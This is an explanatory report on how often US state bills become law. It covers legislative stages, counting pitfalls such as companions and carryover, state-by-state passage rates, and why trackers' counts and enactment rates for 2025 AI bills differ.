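# How often state technology bills become law: base rates for privacy, biometric and AI legislation

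## How a state bill becomes law and what a passage rate measures

State legislatures in the United States introduce many more bills than they enact. In 2025 lawmakers in all fifty states introduced 1,208 bills related to artificial intelligence (AI), and 144 of them, roughly one in eight, became law, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients. People arguing about state AI laws tend to cite the larger number. In December 2025 the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited "over 1,000 different AI bills" in support of an executive order against state AI laws. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said at the signing that more than 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures and that over 100 had passed, as Tech Policy Press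 reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. By then, most of those bills were either dead or waiting for the next session.

The passage rate is the share of introduced bills that become law. A low rate can mean that legislators disliked the proposals, that they ran out of time, that the sponsors never expected to win, or that the count includes the same proposal twice. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what happens to a bill after a legislator files it.

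### The stages of a bill

A bill begins when one or more legislators introduce it in their own chamber. Every state except Nebraska has two chambers, usually a house and a senate. The chamber's leaders send the bill to a standing committee, a group of members who handle one subject under a chair from the majority party. Erickson (2018), in *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting*, told Minnesota legislators that committees are where members hear a bill's supporters and opponents, study its details and consider amendments. She had been the process expert at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) for thirty years.

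If the committee approves the bill, it recommends it to the full chamber, whose consideration of the bill is called floor action. A bill that wins its floor vote crosses to the second chamber and goes through committee and floor action again. Many states set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must have left its first chamber. In 2026 the deadline was February 18 in Virginia and May 29 in California, according to Stateside's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026). Missing the deadline usually ends a bill's chances for the year, but legislators can sometimes get around it. In Iowa, for example, they can move a stalled bill to an appropriations or tax committee, which is exempt from the deadlines, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*.

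The second chamber often changes the text, and both chambers must then agree on a single version. They can use a conference committee, with members from each chamber, to do this. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the bill is enrolled and goes to the governor.

The governor can sign the bill into law, veto it or take no action. In most states, the bill becomes law if the governor doesn't act by the deadline. In eleven states, inaction can instead kill the bill, usually when the legislature has already adjourned. This is called a pocket veto. A legislature can also override a veto, but the rules vary by state, and Idaho doesn't allow overrides of vetoes issued after adjournment.

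Governors stop relatively few of the bills that legislatures pass. In Hawaii's 2023–24 session, the legislature passed 536 bills and 516 became law, according to Civil Beat (2024). New York's governor vetoed a larger share over the same two years, 243 of 1,696 or about one in seven, according to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany.

### Where bills die

Most failed bills die much earlier, and few of them lose a vote. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom, traced all 2,403 California bills that died in 2023–24 and sorted them by what stopped them.

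| What happened to the bill | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriations committee held it on the "suspense file" | 1,045 | 43% |
| The committee chair never gave it a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| Its author withdrew it | 364 | 15% |
| It had a hearing, but no second committee or floor took it up | 274 | 11% |
| Too few members voted | 27 | 1% |
| A majority voted no | 25 | 1% |

The suspense file is a holding list for bills above a cost threshold ($50,000 from the state's general fund, or $150,000 from a special fund), and leaders also use it for politically awkward bills. Some withdrawals are not fully voluntary, because the bill's author has learned in private that it will not pass. Mike Gatto, a former California assemblyman, told CalMatters that some speakers would not let a bill be heard until its author could show the votes, which spared everyone a public defeat. Political scientists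 use the term negative agenda control for this practice, in which a chamber's leaders decide what it votes on by declining to bring bills up.

California is not unusual in letting committees block bills. *Supplemental Appendix for Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2023) uses data on nearly every state chamber over several decades. In 78 percent of its observations, committees under majority-party control could refuse a bill a hearing or keep it from the floor.

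The share of bills that receive floor action varies widely among states. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, collected about a million bills from the fifty states and the District of Columbia and found that 41 percent, on average across states, received floor action. The share was under 15 percent in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75 percent in Colorado and Arkansas. Colorado's voters passed a measure in 1988 that guarantees every bill a public hearing, so a committee chair there cannot block a bill by declining to schedule one. In Massachusetts, committees in the first chamber approve nearly all bills, but only a small percentage then win a floor vote, according to LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020). Committee approval is therefore strong evidence of progress in some states but almost none in Massachusetts.

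When a bill dies because a committee chair never scheduled it, the record contains no vote and usually no stated reason, so readers usually can't tell whether members opposed the policy, the cost or the sponsor.

### Sessions, carryover and repeated bills

Four states (Texas, Montana, North Dakota and Nevada) hold a regular session only in odd-numbered years. A national count of bills for an even year therefore leaves them out, including Texas, where members introduced 7,274 bills in 2025, according to the *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), an analysis for the policy-data company FiscalNote. Seven of the states that meet every year limit the second year of their two-year cycle to particular business, mostly budgets, according to a Montana Legislature publication.

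The remaining states meet annually, and the important difference among them is whether they allow carryover, which keeps a bill unfinished in the first year of a two-year session alive in the second. Van Erven and Stateside both count 25 states that carried bills from 2025 into 2026. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 23 and lists 21 states where unfinished 2025 bills died at the end of the year. New Jersey and Virginia run on the opposite cycle and carry bills from 2026 into 2027.

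Carryover raises the number of bills before legislatures in even years. LexisNexis' *2022 Session Calendar* (2021) projected 169,750 bills for 2022, including 75,150 (44 percent) carried over from 2021. For 2023, the first year of a new cycle in most states, LexisNexis' *2023 Session Calendar* (2022) projected a similar total, 160,500, but with only 12,500 carried over. Comparing bill counts from two Januaries without separating old bills from new ones could therefore suggest a surge in legislation that did not happen.

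A bill carried over to a second year may still be unlikely to pass. In Hawaii, only a handful of carried-over bills finally pass (Fukumoto 2023, *Bills That Die One Year Rarely Pass The Next*). In California, a first-year bill goes back to the clerk unless it clears its first chamber by January 31 of the second year (California Globe, *The Return of Carryover Bills*).

Companion bills also inflate the count, because they put one proposal in the records twice. A companion is a matching bill introduced in the other chamber so that both can work on the proposal at once. NCSL's *Inside the Legislative Process*, a 1990s survey of legislative chambers, lists companions among the devices for speeding bills along. Only one of the pair needs to become law, so an enacted proposal can be counted as one success and one failure.

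Sponsors also reintroduce failed bills, and each attempt counts as a new bill and, if it fails, a new failure. Nevada Appeal's *Nearly a quarter of all bills die in committee passage deadline* reports that a bill to make English the state's official language died again at a committee deadline, along with 245 others, after legislators had proposed it in nearly every session for twenty years.

Legislators also file bills that nobody expects to pass, whether to please constituents or donors, to get press, or to put a position on record. NCSL's survey reports that these are called "hero bills". In New York, about half of all proposals appear in only one chamber. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* calls these mainly symbolic, because a bill there must pass both chambers in the same year. The Massachusetts constitution gives residents a right of petition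 that in effect requires members to introduce constituents' proposals, whether they like them or not. Bucchianeri and colleagues therefore dropped all such bills from their data.

Filing rules also affect passage rates. Twenty-four of the country's 99 legislative chambers limit how many bills members may introduce, according to Civil Beat. In December 2024 California's leaders lowered the cap to 35 bills per member for each two-year session, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. If members introduce fewer bills as a result and the legislature keeps enacting the same number of laws, its passage rate will rise.

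### One set of proposals, several passage rates

A passage rate is the number of bills that became law divided by the number introduced, for a stated set of bills and a stated period. The rate depends heavily on which bills and which period are chosen.

Suppose legislators introduce 100 distinct proposals on one subject in the first year of a two-year session. Thirty have a companion bill, so there are 130 bill numbers. Eight proposals become law that year. Twenty others, none with a companion, carry over into the second year, and four of those become law. The remaining 72 die in the first year, and legislators file no new proposals in the second.

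| Method of counting | Became law | Introduced | Passage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct proposals, both years | 12 | 100 | 12.0% |
| Bill numbers, both years | 12 | 130 | 9.2% |
| Bill numbers, with carried-over bills counted again as new | 12 | 150 | 8.0% |
| Bill numbers, first year only | 8 | 130 | 6.2% |
| Carried-over bills, second year only | 4 | 20 | 20.0% |

All three figures are arithmetically correct. The first is the chance that an idea becomes law within the session, and the second is the chance that a bill number picked at random does. The third is hard to defend as a measure of anything, but it can easily arise. Rogers (2024) wrote that the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 treats some carried-over bills as new because the legislatures give them new web pages and sometimes new numbers.

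In New York, Reinvent Albany counted companion bills as one proposal and found that 1,453 of the 13,375 proposals in 2023–24 became law, or 10.9 percent. Because 6,606 of the proposals existed in both chambers, counting each version separately would give 19,981 bills and a rate of 7.3 percent. Some published rates include the duplicates, such as the Wisconsin figures in Badger Institute's *Stats raise questions about gridlock and political posturing*.

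Other distortions are harder to correct by arithmetic. If a sponsor files the same proposal in five successive sessions and it is enacted in the fifth, the passage rate per bill is 20 percent, even though the proposal became law. Legislators also fold the text of one bill into another by amendment. If the second bill is enacted, the first still counts as dead even though its contents are now law.

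Timing affects a passage rate most when someone calculates it while legislatures are still sitting, because legislators introduce bills early and enact them late. About three-quarters of chambers set a deadline for introductions, according to Erickson, and every legislature has a rush of business at the end of the session. Partway through, the denominator already includes nearly all the bills, but few of them have become law. If two of the eight first-year laws in the invented example had passed by March, the rate at that date would be 2 in 130, or 1.5 percent.

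Van Erven's data stop at August 17, 2026, so she describes the rates for legislatures still in session as minimums. She groups New Jersey with the states whose bills pass within the year or die, but Stateside lists New Jersey's 2026 bills as carrying over into 2027. New Jersey's rate of 2.9 percent therefore probably understates the share of its bills that will eventually pass.

The undercount shrinks as sessions end, but the number of bills also keeps growing. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) put the year's AI bills at 1,080. Its later *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reported 136 laws out of 1,136 bills, or 12 percent. The final count was 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, almost the same rate.

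### What a base rate is for

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that ended in a given way. Forecasters start from it before considering the details of a case, and the obvious base rate for a bill is the passage rate. There is some evidence that passage rates are steady. LexisNexis, which sells predictions about bills, reported that passage patterns varied by less than 2 percent over four two-year cycles, and that each chamber kept closely to its own pattern. This finding covers all the bills in a chamber together, so the rate for a new subject such as AI, where the bills change from year to year, may be less steady.

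A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and choosing it is usually the hard part. For an AI bill in Colorado, a forecaster could reasonably start with the share of all bills introduced in the state in 2026 that it enacted, about 70 percent, or with the share of AI bills that states together enacted in 2025, about 12 percent. Using the Colorado rate assumes that the state's habits determine whether a bill passes, while using the AI rate assumes that the bill's subject does. Past AI bills in Colorado would be a closer match, but there are so few that one or two outcomes can change the rate substantially.

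The right reference class also changes as a bill advances. CalMatters found that nearly all California bills that reach a public hearing or floor vote go on to pass, so the passage rate for newly filed bills greatly underestimates the chances of a bill at either stage.

For any class of bills, the rate and the count must use the same definition of a bill. In the invented example, the legislature enacted 12 laws, which was 12 percent of proposals. A forecaster who applied that rate to the 130 bill numbers would expect about 16 laws, and one who applied it to the 150 entries in a tracker that counts carried-over bills twice would expect 18.

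## Passage rates for all state bills

Van Erven's count for FiscalNote is the broadest recent count of state bills. It covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia, excludes resolutions, and records each bill's status on August 17, 2026. Excluding Arkansas, passage rates range from about 1 percent in Minnesota to about 70 percent in Colorado.

| State | Year of the bills | Introduced | Enacted | Passage rate |
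|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2026 | 626 | 436 | 69.7% |
| Virginia | 2026 | 2,178 | 1,121 | 51.5% |
| Texas | 2025 | 7,274 | 1,206 | 16.6% |
| New York | 2025 | 16,078 | 1,428 | 8.9% |
| New Jersey | 2026 | 9,742 | 280 | 2.9% |
| Minnesota | 2025 | 6,939 | 78 | 1.1% |

In 2026, Arkansas enacted 176 of 182 bills (96.7 percent), but this was a fiscal session limited largely to spending bills the state had to pass. In 2025, when Arkansas held a full session, its rate was about 61 percent, according to the *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) from Quorum, a firm that sells bill-tracking software.

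The years in the table differ because van Erven used different periods for two groups of legislatures. For 21 states, she counted bills introduced in 2026 and enacted in 2026. For the other 30 jurisdictions, where bills carry over or the legislature meets every second year, she followed 2025 bills up to August 2026. A New York bill therefore had more than a year to pass, while a Colorado bill had a few months. Van Erven warns against comparing the two groups directly.

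Several sessions were also still open. New Jersey, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia were in regular session, California and North Carolina had until August 31, Massachusetts was meeting informally, and Missouri had a veto session coming in September. New Jersey's last two-year session suggests how much these legislatures' rates may still rise. In August 2024, FiscalNote's *2024 State Sessions Recap* (2024) counted 44 laws from more than 8,700 New Jersey bills, a rate of 0.5 percent. *Highlights from the 221st New Jersey Legislature State Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, 2026) reports 514 laws by the end of that session. With about 1,500 more bills introduced in 2025, the final rate was close to 5 percent.

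### Why national averages disagree

State Net, the bill-tracking service of LexisNexis, reported in 2020 that state legislatures pass on average about 20 percent of their bills in each two-year session. FiscalNote (2021) gave 21 percent for 2021. FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* (Stowe and Xu, 2025) gave 28 percent for 2025, while Quorum's figures for the first half of 2025 work out to 12 percent. Most of the spread comes from how each firm's rate was calculated and what the firm counted as a bill.

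| Count | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum, January–June 2025 | All bills pooled | 12% |
| van Erven, 2026 | All bills pooled | 16% |
| van Erven, 2026 | Median state | 19.5% |
| LexisNexis, 2020 | Average over a two-year session | about 20% |
| FiscalNote, 2021 | All bills pooled | 21% |
| Stowe and Xu, 2025 | All bills pooled | 21% |
| FiscalNote, 2024 | Mean of the states' rates | 26% |
| Stowe and Xu, 2025 | Mean of the states' rates | 28% |
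| van Erven, 2026 | Mean of the states' rates | 28% |
| van Erven, 2026 | Mean of the 21 single-year states | 34% |

Van Erven's data give a passage rate of 16 percent when all bills are pooled (19,832 laws out of 122,588 bills) and 28 percent when the 51 separate rates are averaged. The mean gives Wyoming, with 260 bills, the same weight as New York, with 16,078. Five states (New York, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Texas and Minnesota) introduced 41 percent of all the bills and enacted 16 percent of the laws, so they lower the pooled rate much more than the mean. The mean describes the passage rate in a typical legislature. The pooled rate is the chance that a bill drawn at random from the whole country becomes law, which is closer to what someone with a national bill count wants to know.

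Passage rates are much higher when a firm counts resolutions, because most resolutions are ceremonial or procedural and chambers adopt nearly all of them. In 2023, the Texas House passed 2,461 of its 2,543 simple resolutions, according to Texas Policy Research. The Texas legislature passed 1,246 of 8,046 bills that year, or 15.5 percent. With every kind of resolution included, it passed 4,550 of 11,807 measures, or 39 percent.

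This probably explains why FiscalNote's pooled rate appears to fall from 21 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in 2026. Stowe and Xu credited Texas with more than 3,200 enacted bills in 2025. Van Erven, who excluded resolutions, counted 1,206 for the same session, and the Texas Association of Counties' *Week in Review* (2025) reported that 1,210 bills passed both houses, before vetoes. The association also counted 8,719 bills filed, compared with van Erven's 7,274, and that higher total would put the Texas rate near 14 percent. The counts for Washington also differ. The Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025) lists 422 laws from 1,905 bills, or 22 percent, while van Erven counted 406 from 2,776, or 14.6 percent. Nationally, MultiState (2024) counted 246,405 bills in 2023 and 2024 together, about 27,000 more than FiscalNote did.

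Passage rates also depend on the period measured. According to California Globe, California introduced 2,159 bills and enacted 1,017 in 2024, and introduced 2,397 and enacted 794 in 2025. The one-year rate fell from 47 percent to 33 percent, but the 2024 laws included bills held over from 2023, which are not among the 2,159 introduced. A two-year rate avoids this problem. Counting partway through the year lowers the rate. Quorum put Illinois at 0.7 percent on June 30, 2025, while van Erven's later count of that year's Illinois bills put it at 8.3 percent.

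### New York's 2023–24 session

New York introduces more bills than any other state over a full session, so how its bills are counted affects every average that pools the states. Reinvent Albany's count for 2023–24 shows the stages at which New York bills stopped advancing.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 13,375 | 100% |
| Introduced in both houses | 6,606 | 49.4% |
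| Passed by both houses | 1,701 | 12.7% |
| Signed into law | 1,453 | 10.9% |

Of the New York proposals introduced in both houses, 22 percent became law, twice the rate for all New York proposals. The overall rate is low partly because many sponsors never found a partner in the other house, or never looked for one. A forecaster can apply the 22 percent rate only once a bill has a companion in the other house, which may be months after the first bill is filed.

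*Tale of the Tape* (2026), an annual review by the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), also reports 1,453 laws for the two years. It counts 17,751 separate bills, about 2,200 fewer than the sum of Reinvent Albany's proposals and pairs. By NYPIRG's count, 8.2 percent of bill numbers became law.

FiscalNote appears to have counted laws twice in New York and Minnesota, probably by marking both the House and the Senate version as enacted whenever one of them became law. Van Erven's FiscalNote total for New York is 1,428, exactly twice the 714 laws that NYPIRG recorded for 2025. The Minnesota total is 78, exactly twice the 39 laws listed for 2025 in the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Legislative Time Capsule*. The exact doubling also suggests that these two totals include no laws after 2025, although van Erven describes them as running to August 2026.

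Counting both versions of a bill as successes distorts the number of laws more than the passage rate. Both versions are also in the denominator, so the result is close to the rate per proposal. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *2007-2008 Regular Session at a Glance* records 8,151 bills, including 3,533 matched pairs, which leaves 4,618 distinct proposals. The session's 330 laws were 4 percent of the bills and 7 percent of the proposals. In New York, multiplying the 16,078 bills by the double-counted rate of 8.9 percent gives about 1,430 laws, twice the 714 that the state made.

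### How steady the rates are

State Net found that passage rates varied by less than 2 percent over four two-year sessions. W. Mark Crain, a data scientist there, said the result surprised its analysts. Two states publish records long enough for an outside check. The figures below divide laws by bill numbers, using NYPIRG's review and the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Number of Bills Introduced and Laws Passed in the Minnesota Legislature, 1849-present*.

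| Session | New York | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| 2013–14 | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| 2015–16 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 2017–18 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 2019–20 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| 2021–22 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2023–24 | 8.2% | 1.1% |

State Net probably studied the sessions in the first four rows, since it published in April 2020. New York's rate changed by 1.3 percentage points over those sessions, which fits the finding. Minnesota's fell by only 2.7 points, but that cut its rate by more than half. A two-point change hardly matters for a state that passes 60 percent of its bills, but it can double or halve a forecast for Minnesota.

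Both states' passage rates changed after 2018. New York's rose to 9.8 percent in 2021–22. NYPIRG attributes the larger number of laws to one party holding both houses and the governorship, as Democrats have since 2019. The change did not show at first because the pandemic held the legislature to 389 laws in 2020. Between 2011–12 and 2023–24, Minnesota's rate fell as the number of bills introduced rose from 5,731 to 11,023 and the number of laws enacted fell from 258 to 126. The record does not show whether the legislature did less or put more into each law.

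States' rankings are steadier than their passage rates. In FiscalNote's 2021 count, the highest rates were in Colorado (81 percent), Louisiana (68 percent) and Utah (65 percent). The same three lead the full-session, single-year states in 2026, at 70, 55 and 53 percent. Minnesota and Missouri were near the bottom in both years, with rates between 1 and 3 percent. Some of the drop at the top may come from a change in what FiscalNote counts, since Colorado's rate was 74 percent in both 2024 and 2025. A forecaster can rely on Colorado passing a far larger share of its bills than New Jersey, but the most recent rate for each state is the better one to use, because a five-year-old rate may be off by ten percentage points.

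### How the mix of states moves a national rate

Because rates differ this much, how many laws a set of bills produces depends mostly on where legislators filed them. At van Erven's rates, 100 bills in New Jersey would produce about 3 laws, and 100 in Colorado would produce about 70. If New Jersey matched the 5 percent rate of its last session, its 100 bills would produce 5.

If legislators in New Jersey and Colorado each file 500 bills on some subject, the expected number of laws is 14 from New Jersey and 348 from Colorado, a combined rate of 36 percent. If New Jersey has 900 bills and Colorado has 100, the expected numbers are 26 and 70, and the combined rate is just under 10 percent, even though neither legislature has become more or less willing to pass bills on the subject.

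Real bill counts shift this way from year to year. New Jersey lawmakers introduced about 8,750 bills in 2024, the first year of their two-year session, and about 1,500 in 2025. The four states whose legislatures meet only in odd years had more than 13,000 bills in 2025 and none in 2024.

The table gives a rough idea of the effect for artificial intelligence (AI) bills. It covers the ten states with the most AI bills introduced in the first half of 2025, according to Quorum, and applies each state's passage rate for all bills, from van Erven, to its number of AI bills.

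| State | AI bills | Passage rate, all bills | Expected laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 105 | 8.9% | 9.3 |
| Texas | 67 | 16.6% | 11.1 |
| California | 56 | 34.6% | 19.4 |
| Maryland | 43 | 41.4% | 17.8 |
| Illinois | 42 | 8.3% | 3.5 |
| Massachusetts | 37 | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| Minnesota | 28 | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| North Carolina | 28 | 7.5% | 2.1 |
| Virginia | 28 | 51.5% | 14.4 |
| Hawaii | 23 | 10.4% | 2.4 |
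| **Total** | **457** | **17.7%** | **81** |

At the 28 percent mean, the same 457 bills would produce 126 laws. Correcting New York and Minnesota for the apparent double count lowers the table's total to about 76. California, Maryland and Virginia account for nearly two-thirds of the expected laws but just over a quarter of the bills, while New York, which has the most bills, accounts for about a ninth of the expected laws. The calculation assumes that AI bills pass at the same rate as other bills in their state. States enacted about 12 percent of their AI bills in 2025, so the mix of states seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap between that rate and the 28 percent mean.

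### What FiscalNote found about digital policy

Van Erven also used an AI model to assign one main topic to each law from the 15 states that enacted the most. Her "Digital" category, which covers AI, privacy and the regulation of online platforms, made up 2.1 percent of enacted bills. She presents this as a sign that few such bills have become law even though many were introduced.

The 2.1 percent is digital policy's share of all laws (203 of 9,843), not the passage rate of digital bills. A topic can have a small share of the laws because its bills usually fail, or because legislators introduced few bills on it. Agriculture had the highest passage rate of any topic in van Erven's sample, at 36 percent, but only 1.6 percent of the laws, a smaller share than digital policy. Social policy bills passed only 25 percent of the time, but they made up 30 percent of the laws because legislators introduced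 11,859 of them.

Elsewhere van Erven reports that passage rates across all the topics ranged from 20 percent, for trade, to 36 percent. At least 20 percent of digital bills must therefore have passed, which implies that legislators in these states introduced between about 560 and 1,015 of them. This suggests that digital bills passed about as often as most others. The data from these 15 states don't support the idea that introductions far outnumber enactments.

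The 20 percent rate is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Van Erven chose the states because they enacted many bills, and together they passed about 27 percent of the bills their members introduced, compared with 16 percent nationally. The sample excludes California, which she calls the most active state on digital policy, as well as Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and New Jersey. She also sorts bills by main topic, so some AI bills count under other topics, such as employment policy for a bill on AI in hiring and healthcare for one on AI in hospitals.

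### Housekeeping and contested bills

A passage rate for all bills combines bills that nobody opposes with bills that industries fight for years. More than a quarter of the laws in van Erven's 15 states (2,780 of 9,843) are in a residual category of mostly appropriations, local measures and procedural bills. In Mississippi the share is 48 percent.

Alex Valdez, a Democratic member of the Colorado House, told Stowe and Xu that around 60 percent of the bills there are clean-up measures and updates, which are usually uncontroversial. He thought that perhaps 100 bills a year were significant and that those were more likely to fail. Colorado introduced about 730 bills in 2025 and enacted 539. If 95 percent of the clean-up bills passed, about 42 percent of the other 290 or so did, far below the state's overall rate of 74 percent. Valdez's 60 percent and the assumed 95 percent are both guesses,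 but any plausible figures would give the other bills a below-average passage rate. A forecaster who gives a disputed AI bill in Colorado a 70 percent chance is probably much too optimistic.

In Washington in 2022, 291 of the 308 bills that passed the legislature received at least one Republican vote, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Almost 95 percent of bills passed in 2022 received bipartisan support* (2022). The other 17 passed on the votes of the Democratic majority alone. One vote is a low bar for calling a bill bipartisan, and the party had reason to publicize the result. The count also leaves out bills that died, so it doesn't show how often party-line proposals pass.

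*Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman 2024) sorts about 1.8 million state bills from 1987 to 2018 by importance. It classes bills that name buildings or honor people as commemorative, bills that a prominent newspaper in the state mentioned as "substantive and significant", and the rest as substantive. In scoring legislators, it gives commemorative bills a weight of 1, substantive bills 5, and substantive and significant bills 10. These classes are a better guide to a bill's importance than to how contested it was, because newspapers also report on popular bills.

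Measuring conflict directly requires knowing who opposed each bill, and few legislatures collect that information systematically. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) uses data from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because those states record the positions organized interests take on each bill.

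## Counts of AI bills, 2023 to 2026

State legislatures have no common label for AI bills, so each organization that counts them decides which to include. Published counts for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208 bills, and the share that became law ranges from about 9 to about 21 percent.

### The main trackers

MultiState builds its AI list by merging the lists it keeps for many clients, so it includes almost anything a client might want to follow, such as autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget money for AI, as well as rules for AI companies. NCSL also keeps a broad list. In fall 2025, Chelsea Canada of NCSL told a conference of state technology officials that legislators had introduced roughly 1,000 AI measures that year and enacted about 100, PYMNTS reported.

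The highest rate, about 21%, comes from a database at the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, which draws mainly on LegiScan, a service that collects legislatures' records. Winters and Weiland (2025) used it in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. On August 11, 2025, the database held 1,065 state bills that had been active that year, of which 219 had become law.

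Other organizations count only the bills that matter to their members or readers. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), the annual review from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on data privacy, covers bills likely to create duties for companies that develop or use AI. It leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education. It lists 210 bills in 42 states and counts 20 of them as enacted. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is stricter, tracking only AI governance bills that apply across industries and leaving out those on a single sector, such as health care or hiring. Winters and Weiland found 56 bills in its July 2025 list, 6 of which had passed.

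The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI legislation, published its own count on October 30, 2025. It found nearly 600 bills in 45 states and 73 laws in 27 states.

New York University's Center on Technology Policy focuses on enacted laws. Its director, Brennen (2026), reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that 46 states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, but he doesn't give the number of bills, so a passage rate can't be calculated from his figures. Readers can check the center's annual reports against the record, because *The State of State Technology Policy* (Center on Technology Policy, 2024) lists every bill the center tracked.

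| Tracker | Rule of inclusion | Date of the 2025 count | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, used by Winters and Weiland | Any AI bill active in 2025 | August 11 | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| MultiState | Broad, including task forces, budget items and autonomous vehicles | Full year | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Transparency Coalition | An advocacy group's own list | October 30 | nearly 600 | 73 | about 12% |
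| IAPP | Governance bills that apply across private industry | July | 56 | 6 | 10.7% |
| NCSL, reported by PYMNTS | Broad | Fall | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| FPF, by Gluck and colleagues | Bills likely to affect companies that develop or use AI | October | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| NYU, by Brennen | AI laws only | Full year | not given | 159 | none |

Even one organization's figures can differ slightly. MultiState gives 144 laws for 2025 in its annual review and 145 on its tracking page, and either 634 or 635 bills for 2024.

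### Why rates for the same year differ

A broad definition of an AI bill can raise or lower the enactment rate, because it adds study committees and budget items, which legislators tend to pass, but also hundreds of bills that never get a hearing. CAID (2026), which runs a tracker of state AI legislation, counted 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but only 38 with AI as their main subject. Thirteen of the 38 (34 percent) had become law, but nine of the 38 were from 2026, and legislators had probably not yet decided most of those.

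Organizations also disagree about which bills affect business. NCSL counted 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* (2026), while FPF counted 210 and IAPP 56. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke also tracks bills that affect private developers and users of AI, but its *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) leaves out insurance, education, elections and deepfakes, among other subjects. Excluding deepfakes alone would remove 67 of the 144 laws MultiState counted.

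The broad and narrow lists are easier to reconcile for laws than for bills. MultiState found that 28 of its 144 laws impose mandates on private developers or users of AI, which is not far from the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF's) 20. It did not publish the same breakdown for its 1,208 bills, so the share of such mandates that pass can't be calculated from its figures. Over a longer period, FPF's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states for 2023 through 2025, while MultiState counts 243 for 2024 and 2025 alone.

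Breadth does not fully explain the Vanderbilt figure, because MultiState's rule is also broad and MultiState found 75 fewer laws over a longer period. Resolutions may account for part of the difference, since LegiScan lists them along with bills and legislatures adopt most of them. Winters and Weiland describe all 219 measures as signed into law without separating them by type, so it's unclear how many, if any, are resolutions. If 75 were adopted resolutions, removing them from both the laws and the total would leave 144 laws out of 990 bills, or 14.5 percent. Large spending bills that mention AI once could have a similar effect, since legislatures have to pass a budget.

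FPF's rate has a different problem, which is that about 30 percent of its 210 bills concern government use of AI or state strategy, while its 20 enacted bills exclude measures that deal only with government use. (Gluck and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, but the 20 they list fit the narrower definition in their endnotes.) Without the government and strategy bills, the rate is about 14 percent (20 of about 147).

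The 20 also include nine bills, eight in California and one in New York, that were enrolled but still awaiting the governor's decision when FPF published its review. Governors had signed the other 11. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then vetoed one of the nine, the LEAD for Kids Act, on children's use of chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Two more of the California bills, on automated decisions at work and on digital replicas of people, are missing from MultiState's November 2025 list of new laws with private-sector mandates. Without those three bills, FPF's count falls to 17 laws, which is 8 percent of all 210 bills or about 12 percent of the 147.

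IAPP's list is so short that counting one more bill as passed raises a rate based on 56 bills by almost two percentage points. New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for developers of the most advanced AI models, could be counted either way in July 2025, because it had passed the legislature but the governor had not yet acted on it.

Counts also depend on their date. NYU counted 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025, and 159 by the end of the year, so a midyear count missed about a quarter of the year's laws. The Vanderbilt rate is more surprising for this reason, because it dates from August and is still the highest in the table. Winters and Weiland describe the other 846 bills as having stalled or failed, but legislatures were still considering some of them. MultiState counted seven states still in session in late November.

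Midyear figures can also be repeated long after they are out of date. Built In reports more than 100 AI laws in 38 states for the first half of 2025 and attributes the count to NCSL. In February 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa 2026) gave roughly 100 laws in 38 states for all of 2025. By then NYU had counted laws in 46 states.

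Companion bills have a smaller effect. MultiState merges New York's companion bills in its list of laws but not in its list of introductions, which lowers its rate. Quorum found 105 AI bills in New York in the first half of 2025. Even if all of them were in companion pairs, merging the pairs would remove only about 52 bills and raise MultiState's national rate from 11.9 to 12.5 percent. MultiState also counts two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024 toward 2025, because they belonged to the 2025 session.

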